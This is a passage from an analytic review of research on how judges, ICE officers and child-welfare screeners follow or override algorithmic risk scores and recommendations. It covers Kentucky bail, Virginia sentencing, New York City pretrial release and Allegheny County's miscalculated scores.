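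Albright puts the rise in no-money bail at about 15 points. If 15 more defendants in every 100 received no-money bail but only 4 more were released, then about 11 of the 15 would have been released anyway. This split is approximate because the two figures come from somewhat different samples and periods, but it suggests that judges followed the recommendation mostly in cases where it made little difference to whether the defendant stayed in jail. Because of the law, those 11 defendants still avoided the cost of bail, and perhaps some time in custody.

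Kentucky later tried taking the decision away from judges in minor cases. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) studied a programme that automatically released low-level arrestees without bail. The programme cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points and rearrests by 0.7 points, though the rise in rearrests could be chance. The programme had a clear effect on detention, while the 2011 recommendation had very little. The comparison is inexact because the programme's effect was measured in hours of detention and the recommendation's in release rates, and because the programme's defendants faced lesser charges.

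Judges in one large Texas county were more receptive. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compared people booked just before and just after the county adopted risk scores. After adoption, judges released more people without requiring money, and pretrial detention fell.

### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

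The rise in no-money bail after June 2011 could have several causes. Judges may have become more lenient with everyone that summer, or some may have started paying attention to risk levels only when the law required it. Albright examined each possibility using about 131,000 initial bail decisions. She excluded offences for which the law required police to stop making arrests, because the mix of those cases would have changed.

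She began by comparing low- and moderate-risk defendants, who received the new recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. No-money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, a relative increase of about 50%. If judges had become more lenient in general, it would have risen in both groups, but there was no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Economists call this method differences-in-differences because it subtracts the change in the group the policy did not affect from the change in the group it did.

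The share of defendants given no-money bail rose at every score from 0 to 13. For defendants with a score of 0, it rose by 14.8 percentage points from 60%. For those with a score of 13, it rose by 10.1 points from 18%, a much larger relative increase.

Albright also looked at defendants close to the cutoff, because high-risk defendants are not an ideal comparison group for people with no criminal record. COMPAS scores in Broward County illustrate this method, called regression discontinuity. COMPAS labels a score of 4 "low" and a score of 5 "medium". Defendants just below and just above that line have similar records, and one more old conviction could move a person across it. If judges responded only to the underlying facts, their decisions would become gradually harsher as scores rose, so a sudden jump between 4 and 5 suggests that they are responding to the label. The economist Bo Cowgill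 applied this method to the Broward cutoffs in 2018 and, by Albright's account, found that the change of label affected criminal proceedings.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) reports that release rates also fell sharply at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

Regression discontinuity estimates an effect only for people near the cutoff. It also assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly there, and in Kentucky two other things did. Defendants with 14 points got no recommendation of leniency, but they were also labeled "high" instead of "moderate" and were more likely to have a prior felony conviction (about 60%, compared with 40% just below the cutoff). After the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get no-money bail than those just above it, but part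 of that gap came from the label and the felony records.

Both of those differences also existed before June 2011, so Albright subtracted the gap in that earlier period, 6.5 percentage points, from the later gap. The remaining 6.2 points are the estimated effect of the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants with a score of 14 received no-money bail, that is an increase of about 40%.

The subtraction works only if judges were already using the risk levels before the law. If some were ignoring them, the "high" label would have had less effect before the law than after it, and part of the 6.2 points would be due to the label. The records don't show what officers and judges discussed on the phone, so Albright estimated the label's effect from the other cutoff, between scores of 5 and 6. There the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation is the same on both sides, because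 both groups are recommended for leniency after the law and neither is before it.

| Cutoff | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (only the label differs) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (after the law, the recommendation differs too) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

At the lower cutoff, the gap before the law was 80% as large as the gap after it (7.9 divided by 9.9). Albright infers from this that judges consulted risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law required it. She assumes that they did so equally often at both cutoffs, and that judges who had been ignoring the levels responded to them the same way as other judges once they began consulting them.

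In the other 20% of cases, judges may not have used the label before the law. If the label, rather than felony records, caused the whole 6.5-point gap before the law, its full effect would be 6.5 divided by 0.8, or about 8.1 points. A fifth of that, 1.6 points, would then come from judges newly hearing the label. Subtracting it from 6.2 leaves 4.6, so the recommendation raised no-money bail for marginal cases by between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30 to 40%.

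Albright's first estimate, 50%, covered all low- and moderate-risk defendants. The estimate then fell to 30 to 40%, partly because Albright was studying a different group of defendants. At the cutoff, the raw gap of 12.7 points shrank by more than half.

The lower limit is also uncertain because it depends heavily on the 80% estimate, which comes from less than three months of cases before the law and a 2-point change that could be due to chance. If judges had been using risk levels in only 60% of cases, the same calculation would give a lower limit of about 1.9 points.

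Albright has another test that doesn't depend on the 80%, using people arrested for misdemeanours who scored 0 and had no convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. Any judge could tell that these defendants were low-risk, so the label "low" should have added nothing. After the law, the share of them given no-money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. They made up only 7% of cases, but I think they are the most persuasive evidence that judges responded to the recommendation itself.

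### Information or protection from blame

A recommendation might influence a judge by conveying information about risk. A lenient recommendation implies that the defendant's risk is low or moderate, which the judge may not have known. Albright suggests instead that a lenient recommendation reduces the blame a judge would face for a mistaken release. If a judge releases someone on the legislature's advice and that person commits a crime, the legislature shares the blame.

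The second explanation builds on the selective labels problem. Judges are more likely to be blamed for releasing a defendant who commits a crime than for jailing one who would have behaved well, because only the first mistake can be seen.

In Albright's model, the judge sets money bail when

p × M > q × D

Here p is the chance of misconduct if the judge requires no money, and M is the blame that would follow. The chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail is q, and D is the damage to the judge's reputation from jailing someone. Suppose M is 10, D is 2 and q is one half. The judge then sets money bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10%. If a recommendation halves the blame, to 5, the threshold rises to 20%. Defendants whose chance of misconduct is between 10% and 20% now avoid money bail, even though the judge's view of their risk hasn't changed.

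The two explanations predict different results in Kentucky. If only information mattered, judges who already knew the risk level should not have changed their decisions, because the recommendation followed mechanically from it. If blame mattered, no-money bail should have risen for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed flat for high-risk ones. Albright found the second pattern, including among people with a score of 0.

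This is good evidence against the idea that recommendations work only by informing judges about risk. It is weaker evidence that blame explains the effect, because other explanations predict the same pattern. Some judges may have felt a duty to follow the legislature, or taken the law as a sign that they had been jailing too many people. Having to give a reason, even a two-word one, may also have discouraged a few from setting bail. Green and Chen's volunteers changed how heavily they weighed risk after seeing a score, even though they had no reputation to protect. Another version of the abstract of Albright's paper attributes the effect to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which fits the evidence better than a specific claim about liability.

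The model also assumes that misconduct after money bail does not hurt the judge, because the judge was suitably harsh. That assumption looks too strong. Albright herself cites the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime. The risk assessment made the criticism worse, because the bail did not match it.

The fading of the law's effect is hard to reconcile with the blame explanation too. The recommendation stayed in force, so any protection from blame it gave judges should have lasted. Judges may have found that voters blamed them anyway, or the attention that came with a new law may have worn off. Albright's data end in mid-2013 and can't show why the effect faded.

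If judges follow recommendations partly to avoid blame, a judge may follow one despite knowing something that makes it look wrong, because following it is safer for the judge. This differs from anchoring and automation bias, in which the score distorts a person's judgment, and better training in how to read a score would not prevent it.

### Elections

Judges who fear blame should be most cautious shortly before an election. Stevenson and Doleac argued in 2018 that a low risk rating could in theory give elected judges "political cover" for leniency, but that Kentucky's experience showed it might achieve little. They contrasted Kentucky with New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. New Jersey's reform also changed much else, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of appointing judges.

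In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) followed one court through an election, comparing judges who were up for reelection in 2017 with colleagues who were not. Just before the vote, the judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

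The quick return suggests that these judges had learned nothing new about risk. It fits the idea that releasing someone against a recommendation to detain is especially dangerous for a judge's career when voters are paying attention. But voters may punish a judge for releasing a person with a long record whether or not a tool advised against it, and tools tend to flag people with long records. Comparing defendants just above and just below the cutoff in the weeks before an election would help separate these explanations.

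The sample also includes few judges. Its 38,953 bail hearings, held between November 2016 and July 2019, were decided by 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for reelection. Angelova and colleagues report that, over the whole period, judges released 67% of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining and 88% of those it recommended releasing. Judges in this court therefore overrode most recommendations to detain, and the election led some of them to follow the tool more often for a few months.

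Pretrial misconduct barely changed around the election, and the researchers conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. The misconduct finding is weaker than it sounds because only a fifth of hearings came with a recommendation to detain. Even a 10-point drop in the release rate for that group would lower the overall rate by only 2 points, and any effect on misconduct would be smaller still and hard to detect. Determining whether judges' overrides are accurate in general requires comparing outcomes, not just release rates.

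### Immigration detention

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers decide whether to detain or release people while their immigration cases proceed. Like bail judges, they consider flight risk and danger. Until June 2017, their risk-assessment software could recommend release, recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. On June 5, ICE removed release as a possible recommendation. It also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and the software began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

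Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after that date, using a regression discontinuity based on the date instead of the risk score. The people officers processed in early June were probably much like those processed in late May, so a sudden change in decisions suggests that the software caused it. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

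The size of the effect is consistent with Albright's, but unlike hers, Hausman's evidence does not separate the effect of recommendations from that of predictions. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time, and Hausman says he can't measure how much each change mattered. An officer who detained more people in mid-June may have been responding to a higher score, the missing recommendation or both.

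ICE officers also differ from judges in other ways, so blame is only one of several plausible explanations. They answer to supervisors and may have taken the new software as an instruction from their employer. Before the change, they overrode recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Studies of bail judges have found frequent overrides in both directions, including many harsh ones for defendants rated low-risk, particularly Black defendants. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain the difference.

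After June 5, officers became slightly more willing to release someone against the tool's recommendation to detain, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. An officer with a good reason to release a particular person therefore had to expect a dispute with a superior that following the tool would have avoided.

After the tool stopped recommending release, officers overrode it only slightly more often, and about half of the people whom ICE would have released in May stayed in detention in June. The people in custody had not become more dangerous, and officers still had the authority to release them. If officers had been treating the tool as one input to their own judgment, they should have overridden it much more often.

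## Whose scores judges follow and whose they set aside

ICE officers overrode recommendations to release much more readily than recommendations to detain. Judges also override recommendations for some defendants more than others, often depending on age and race, so a court's average rate of following recommendations can hide large differences in which defendants receive leniency. The most detailed evidence comes from felony sentencing in Virginia.

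### Virginia's sentencing score

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened prison terms for violent crime. To free up prison space, it set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and a state commission built a risk score to identify them. Courts across the state began using the score in July 2002. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared sentences from roughly two years on either side of that date.

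The score covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's voluntary guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for the offence, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status to predict a new felony conviction within three years. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 added for five or more earlier jail or prison terms. If the total fell below a cutoff, the state recommended diversion, which meant probation or, for someone facing prison, possibly a shorter stay in jail. The judge saw this recommendation as a ticked box on the cover sheet and was free to ignore it.

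Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The second figure combines people who avoided jail with people who got shorter terms, which makes it a little hard to interpret. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published paper has almost the same estimate and also gives the difference in months: 1.75, compared with an average sentence of 10.7. The margin of error on the percentage is wide, from about 2% to 45%, so the evidence shows more clearly that judges responded than by how much.

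Judges still overrode most of the recommendations. They diverted 44% of the defendants whom the score recommended for diversion, and 16% of those it did not. (Hausman's summary of the study, in *Risk Assessment as Policy*, gives a higher figure of 27% for the second group.)

The score did not reduce incarceration among nonviolent offenders overall. Judges gave shorter sentences to defendants with low scores and longer ones to those with high scores, and the two changes cancelled out. The legislature had meant the ticked box as a reason for leniency, but judges seem to have also sentenced defendants more harshly when the box was not ticked.

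Moving jail time from low-risk to high-risk people should have reduced crime, but Stevenson and Doleac could not detect a reduction. In the appendix, the share of defendants with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points from 12%. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of nearly 2. The working paper contained a faint sign of fewer new charges after five to seven years, but the appendix does not. One of a dozen measures of reoffending, convictions within three years of release, rose by 1.6 points, but that may be chance given the number of measures.

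The score was also a weak predictor. Its AUC was 0.579, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial tools, so it put about four in ten pairs of defendants in the wrong order. The researchers' own machine-learning model, which had more information and used race, reached only 0.591. They note that prediction is harder when everyone in the sample has committed a similar low-level offence. Because the score was so weak, following it more closely could not have prevented much crime.

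Judges also used the score less over time. They diverted 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35–40% by 2017. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The effects of Kentucky's reform faded similarly. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the novelty may have worn off, or that judges tried the score and did not find it useful.

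### Why judges spare the young

The clearest pattern in the Virginia judges' overrides is leniency toward young defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. They also report in the appendix that young defendants' sentences were about 23% shorter than those of older defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge.

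Young defendants nevertheless did worse after courts began using the score, because it rated so many of them high-risk. Their chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. To see how much judges' discretion had protected them, the researchers simulated a court in which judges always followed the score. Everyone below the cutoff avoided jail, and everyone above it received the typical sentence for their score and guideline range, regardless of age. In that simulation, the relative increase for young defendants was 15 percentage points.

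The 15-point figure depends on how full adherence is defined. Under the four definitions in the appendix, the increase would have been 8 to 16 points, compared with an actual increase of 4 to 5. The lowest estimate assumes that people facing prison would get a year in jail instead of no time. Across these definitions, judges' overrides removed roughly half to three-quarters of the increase that full adherence would have caused.

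Sentencing is meant to punish people according to blame as well as to prevent crime, and courts have long treated youth as a reason to blame someone less. A judge could agree that a 20-year-old has a 30% chance of reoffending and a 40-year-old has a 20% chance, and still think the 20-year-old deserves a lighter sentence. Because young people reoffend more, this leniency would look like an error if the judge's only aim were to prevent crime. In the 2024 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac describe the pattern of overrides as suggestive of "alternative objectives".

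If researchers comparing judges with algorithms assume that judges care only about risk, they will mistake every act of mercy for a prediction error and overestimate how much crime an algorithm could prevent. Stevenson and Doleac raise this concern about a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that an algorithm making pretrial detention decisions could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people.

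The evidence that judges had a different aim is fairly good, though indirect. Judges were also more likely to divert women and unemployed people than others with the same score, which fits a general pattern of mercy. If judges were spotting risks that the official score missed, their overrides might have tracked a second risk score that the researchers built, but the researchers found no sign of this. That result doesn't rule out that judges used private information, because the second score came from much the same court records as the first.

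Nobody asked the judges how likely they thought each defendant was to reoffend. Some may have underestimated how strongly age predicts crime. Others may have been lenient because they expected young offenders to grow out of crime. That forecast could be right over ten years but wrong over the three the score covers. I suspect many judges could not say which of these reasons influenced them.

Judges can offset the weight a score puts on age only if they know about it. In a survey of Virginia judges described in Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), only 29% were "very familiar" with the tool they used, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. Stevenson and Slobogin, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, worry that a judge who sees "high risk" without knowing that age produced it may take it as a sign of bad character.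 Youth would then count against a defendant whom the same judge would have treated leniently for being young. San Quentin News' *Risk assessment tools designed against youth offenders* reports their finding that age accounts for roughly 60% of the COMPAS score for violent reoffending.

Sparing young defendants jail probably increases crime. Defendants just above Virginia's cutoff, who were more likely to be locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years. The difference was not statistically significant for new convictions. If jail has a similar effect on people under 23, some of those whom judges diverted committed crimes that jail would have delayed or prevented. Whether treating young people as less blameworthy justifies allowing those crimes is a moral question that a more accurate score would not settle.

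### Black and white defendants with the same score

Virginia's score did not use race, but Black defendants had higher scores. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the gap. But Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that introducing the score widened racial differences in sentencing across the state. Judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly, so the score may have added little. The data are too noisy to rule out a relative increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' sentences.

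Judges also treated defendants with the same score differently. The appendix compares sentences for Black defendants and others of the same sex, age group, employment and marital status:

| Also comparing only people with... | How much longer Black defendants' sentences were |
|---|---|
| the same risk score | 27% |
| the same score and guideline sentence | 15% |
| the same score, guideline sentence and judge | 12% |

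Black defendants might get longer sentences because they more often live where judges are severe, or because individual judges are harsher with Black defendants than with others. The last row compares each judge's cases only with that judge's other cases, which removes differences in severity between judges, and most of the gap remains. This doesn't prove that judges were responding to race, because the comparison leaves out much of what a judge sees, and prosecutors negotiate many of the sentences.

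It is less clear that judges gave the score's recommendation less weight for Black defendants. One abstract of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) states that judges followed leniency recommendations more often for white defendants, but the full working paper finds no significant racial difference among people recommended for diversion. Among those rated higher-risk, judges made exceptions more often for white defendants, by about 3 points.

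Racial gaps grew among the half of judges whose sentences responded most to the cutoff. Relative to white defendants, Black defendants' chance of incarceration by these judges rose by about 4 percentage points and their sentences by about 17%. Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but hesitate to generalise, since these judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways and the measure of responsiveness was noisy.

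In Kentucky, differences between counties mattered more. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that racial gaps widened after the state's 2011 law began recommending release without money bail. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this largely to judges in some regions following the recommendations more than judges in others.

A reform can create a statewide racial gap in bail decisions even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose a state has two counties, and judges in both grant no-money bail to 30% of defendants of each race. After a reform, judges in the first county raise this to 60% for everyone, and judges in the second change nothing. If 80% of the state's white defendants and 20% of its Black defendants are in the first county, the statewide rate becomes 54% for white defendants and 36% for Black defendants, a gap of 18 percentage points.

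Albright also found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Getting reluctant counties to adopt the recommendations would shrink the regional gap, but it would not address judges who trust a "low risk" label less when the defendant is Black.

A defendant's wealth may also change how a judge uses a score, as it did in the vignette experiment by Skeem and colleagues.

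### New York City's release recommendations

The largest recent study of adherence to risk scores covers 251,917 New York City arraignments from 2021 to 2023. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares judges' decisions with a score from 0 to 25 that predicts whether someone will attend every court date. A higher score means attendance is more likely. Most people get a recommendation for release on recognizance, which means release without bail or supervision.

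| Charge | Share recommended for release | Judges released when the tool recommended it | Judges imposed conditions or detention when the tool recommended against release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |

In violent felony cases, judges followed nearly every recommendation against release but fewer than a third of those in favour. They set bail or ordered detention in 41% of the cases where release was recommended, and ordered supervised release in 29%. Even people with the maximum score of 25 got unconditional release in only 39% of violent felony cases, although 96% of all released people with that score attended every court date.

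It is again unclear what judges are trying to achieve with these overrides, but the law differs from Virginia's. New York doesn't let judges set bail because they think a defendant is dangerous. They are supposed to decide based on what will bring the person back to court, and people charged with violent felonies are, if anything, more likely to return. Gun charges in particular are associated with better attendance, yet judges followed release recommendations in only 11% of violent felony cases involving firearms, compared with 48% of those involving assault. Some judges may wrongly believe that a serious charge makes people more likely to flee. Others may be trying to protect the public, or themselves, even though the law asks them to consider only flight. The law itself is not entirely clear, because it also requires judges to consider a list of other factors, including any history of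 using guns.

Among people charged with violent felonies, the tool recommended release for 77–78% of each of the Black, Hispanic and white groups. Judges followed the recommendation for 43% of white people, 32% of Hispanic people and 26% of Black people. Goh and colleagues controlled for borough, year, age, sex, charge severity, criminal record, housing and access to a phone. These controls reduced the 17-point gap between Black and white people to 9 points, and the gap in bail or detention from 15 points to 6. Across all charges, the remaining difference in release was 3 points.

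The researchers didn't have data on the exact charge or the alleged facts, and the difference between assault and gun cases suggests that such details matter a lot to judges. They also compared people within the same borough, who may have appeared before different judges. The remaining 9 points could therefore include differences in the cases or in which judge heard them, as well as differences in how one judge treats similar people.

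Goh and colleagues attribute the part of the gap that disappeared to judges giving too much weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which are already factored into the score. The evidence for this double counting is weaker than it looks, because people with old warrants tend to have lower scores even within the group recommended for release, and they are somewhat less likely to attend court. Judges who release fewer of them may be following the score itself and ignoring the cutoff. Comparing people with identical scores would be a better test.

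High adherence can also reflect a court's general leniency. In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges followed 72% of release recommendations, compared with 39–43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. But they were also the most likely to release people the tool did not recommend for release. They seem to release more people whatever the tool recommends, so their adherence isn't good evidence that they trust it.

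### Equal errors, unequal decisions

Many proposals for making algorithms fair focus on the score. A popular definition of fairness, noted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, requires the score to have the same error rate for different groups. A score can meet that standard and still lead to very unequal decisions if judges override it more often for some groups than for others.

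Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 defendants, of whom 700 would behave well if released and 300 would not. In both groups, the score wrongly rates 140 of the 700 as high-risk and 90 of the 300 as low-risk. It therefore recommends releasing 650 people in each group. Judges jail everyone it recommends detaining. They also jail 10% of the people recommended for release in Group A and 30% in Group B, and they are no better than chance at picking out those who would misbehave.

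| People who would have behaved well | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailed because the score was wrong | 140 | 140 |
| Jailed because the judge overrode a correct score | 56 | 168 |
| Total jailed, out of 700 | 196 (28%) | 308 (44%) |

The score's error rate is 20% for both groups, so an audit of the score alone would find nothing wrong, but people in Group B who would have behaved well are much more likely to be in jail. The extra overrides in Group B catch a few more people who would have misbehaved (27, compared with 9 in Group A), but they also lead to 112 more people being jailed needlessly.

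The judges in this example need not be thinking about group membership. They might override the recommendation for anyone with an old warrant. If the score already fully accounts for warrants, and 10% of low-risk people in Group A and 30% in Group B have an old one, applying this rule to everyone produces exactly these figures.

Overrides can narrow gaps too. If the score had wrongly flagged more people in Group B, judges could have offset this by overriding more of its recommendations to detain them. Virginia's judges did something like this for young defendants, and child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County partly offset a racial gap in their tool's recommendations. So a score's error rates can't show whether discretion will make decisions more or less equal.

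### Citing the score and ignoring it

Interviews with judges help explain why overrides are uneven. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, along with prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers. The judges invoked scores selectively, often to justify a punitive sanction. A score could help them get through a heavy caseload, show that they were protecting the public, or defend a decision that might attract criticism.

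Techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), a press account of the research, reports that judges often followed the score when they thought a charge stemmed from poverty or addiction and posed little threat to public safety. They did so because a mistake in these cases would do little harm to their reputation. One judge compared this role to calling "balls and strikes".

New York's figures fit this account. Judges there followed most release recommendations for misdemeanours, where a mistake is unlikely to make the news, and few for violent felonies. But the figures would look much the same if the judges had never opened the assessment and were simply strict about serious charges. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether judges considered the assessment.

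Judges sometimes use a score to defend leniency instead. Virginia's separate tool for sex offences, introduced in 2001, can only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, but Stevenson and Doleac found in the working paper that sentences for rape fell by about 24% after its introduction. Several judges told them that they could point to a low score as a second opinion if the person reoffended. Both sets of interviews suggest that judges value a score partly because it helps them defend their decisions, which would lead them to set it aside when it conflicts with the decision they want to make.

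Judges' accounts of their own habits may not be reliable. In a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, cited by Esthappan, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with a pretrial tool's recommendations. Adherence was lower in Kentucky's court records and New York's felony cases, though the survey also covered other courts.

Some judges don't use the score at all. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The commission had introduced a sentencing tool in July 2020, after a decade of work. Judges overwhelmingly ignored it and called it "useless" and "a non-thing". The commission's own early analysis found no effect on sentences.

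Pruss calls this algorithm aversion, but she argues that distrust of such tools or anxiety about automation can't explain it, because even judges who strongly supported risk assessment were critical of this one. She blames three features of how the courts and the commission worked. The tool was supposed to prompt judges to order a background report on a defendant, but counties already had their own customs about when to order one. The commission also informed judges poorly about the tool and, after years of public criticism, had removed most of what it displayed.

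An earlier design showed the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The final version showed only "Additional Information" for both low-risk and high-risk defendants and "NA" for everyone else, so judges could not tell from "Additional Information" which of the two a defendant was.

Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and she thinks they probably knew more about risk assessment than their colleagues. If so, the tool may have had even less influence on the judges she did not talk to.

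## What people did when the score or guideline shown was miscalculated

Miscalculated scores are an unusually direct test of whether people catch errors, because researchers can later work out the correct number and check whether anyone acted on the wrong one. It would be unethical to give judges or child-welfare workers false numbers on purpose, so the evidence comes from accidents. In Allegheny County, a software fault gave hotline screeners wrong risk scores. In Maryland, court staff made mistakes when they calculated recommended sentences.

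### How Allegheny's scores went wrong

The version of the AFST that the county launched in August 2016 ran two models on every child connected with a call. One estimated the chance that the child would be placed outside the home, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The screener saw only the highest score across both models and all the children. If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the software also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report.

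The software looked up each family's history in the county's databases during the call, and some lookups wrongly returned zero. For example, if a mother had three earlier reports and a stay in jail, the model might receive a zero for both, and the family would be shown a score of 13 instead of 17. The screener could read about the reports and the jail stay in the county's records. But the software displayed only the score, so the screener couldn't tell from the screen that the model hadn't received this information.

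*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score each screener saw with one that the same models later calculated from corrected inputs. A few scores changed because the details of the case did, such as when a different adult became the suspected perpetrator after the call, rather than because of an error. The study covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. It excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, families already under investigation and calls for which the tool gave no score.

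The same team published an expanded analysis in 2022, and it gives a fuller picture of the errors. Of the 10,946 reports that Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined from the period after the launch, only 22% had exactly the right score. In 53% the shown score was too low, and in 24% it was too high. Most errors were small, and only about 10% of reports were off by more than five points. But even a small error could remove a flag:

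| | Flag shown | Flag not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flag should have appeared | 891 | 1,958 |
| Flag should not have appeared | 41 | 8,056 |

The software failed to flag 69% of the reports that should have had a flag. It wrongly added a flag in only 41 cases. In seven of those, the displayed score was correct and only the flag was wrong, because the flag depended on the placement model alone.

### What the screeners did

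De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners' decisions followed the recalculated score more closely than the one they were shown. Screeners sent around 30% of the reports with the lowest shown scores for investigation, but very few of those with the lowest recalculated scores. Among reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. Among reports that should have had a mandatory flag, they sent about the same share for investigation whatever score they saw, even when the shown placement score was more than 12 points too low.

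Screeners would have produced the same pattern if they had ignored the tool completely, but their decisions changed when it arrived. The overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many cases as it had staff for. However, screeners sent 71% of the highest-risk reports (those that qualified for a flag on the recalculated score) for investigation after the launch, up from 58% before, and screened in fewer low-risk and moderate-risk reports.

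The flag can't account for all of that rise. In the 2022 analysis, which used a somewhat different set of reports, the screen-in rate for the highest-risk group rose from 65% to 77%. Most reports in that group had no flag, yet screeners sent them for investigation about as often as the flagged ones. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of the unflagged reports had fairly high scores. They also suggest that the tool may have drawn screeners' attention to family histories in general, much as seeing a score changed how Green and Chen's volunteers weighed risk. If so, the tool changed how screeners read the files even when the score was wrong.

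Something else may have changed at the hotline in August 2016, when the tool was introduced. The researchers checked for a gradual trend by comparing 2015 with the first seven months of 2016, and found similar screen-in rates at each score. That comparison would not detect another change that began in August.

### How much of this was correction

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) covers 14,475 child-welfare reports from December 2016 to July 2018 for which both the shown score and the correct one were available. Among reports with the same shown score, screeners sent underestimated ones for investigation 27 percentage points more often than correctly scored ones. That gap is too large to be the effect of correction alone. Each extra point on the shown score was associated with an investigation rate about 2.6 percentage points higher, so if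 screeners had simply added back the missing points, the typical underestimate would have had to be about ten points. Few errors were close to that large.

The underestimated families must therefore have differed in other ways, most likely because of how the fault worked. Replacing a count with zero changes nothing for a family with no history, so the lowered scores belonged mostly to families with a history in their files. A screener who read the files and barely looked at the score would have screened in more of these families. Fogliato and colleagues trained models that could partly predict the errors from the other data, which confirmed that the errors were not random.

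Their regression supports this reading. It compared reports with the same recalculated score, controlling for month, screener and allegation type. Screeners were more likely to screen in reports whose displayed score had been too low than correctly scored ones, by an amount that would raise a 57% chance to about 69%. Had they corrected exactly for the error, they would have treated the two groups alike. Investigations of the families with underestimated scores were also more likely to lead to services or reopen an earlier case, by an amount that would raise a 33% chance to about 58%. The screeners seem to have noticed risk that even the recalculated score did not capture.

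This is good evidence that the extra investigations were worthwhile, but it has two weaknesses. Investigators could read the same thick files as the screeners and may have been responding to the same history, although they never saw the score, so it can't have influenced them directly. Also, nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families whom screeners didn't refer to them.

Screeners did much less to correct scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the top band, where screeners were less likely to send an overestimated report for investigation than a correctly scored one. In Cheng and Chouldechova's data, overestimation lowered the screen-in rate by 1.9 percentage points among reports shown the same score, or by 3.7 points after controlling for the allegations and other details of the report. Cheng and Chouldechova call overestimates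 "sticky" and suggest that screeners either find them harder to spot or worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly.

Because the errors were small, it is hard to tell how much they carried through into screeners' decisions. If a score is two points too high and each point shifts the screen-in rate by one to three percentage points, even a screener who corrected the error completely would change the rate by only a few percentage points, which a study could easily miss. The weak response to overestimates is therefore only modest evidence that screeners copied them.

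### The 41 false flags

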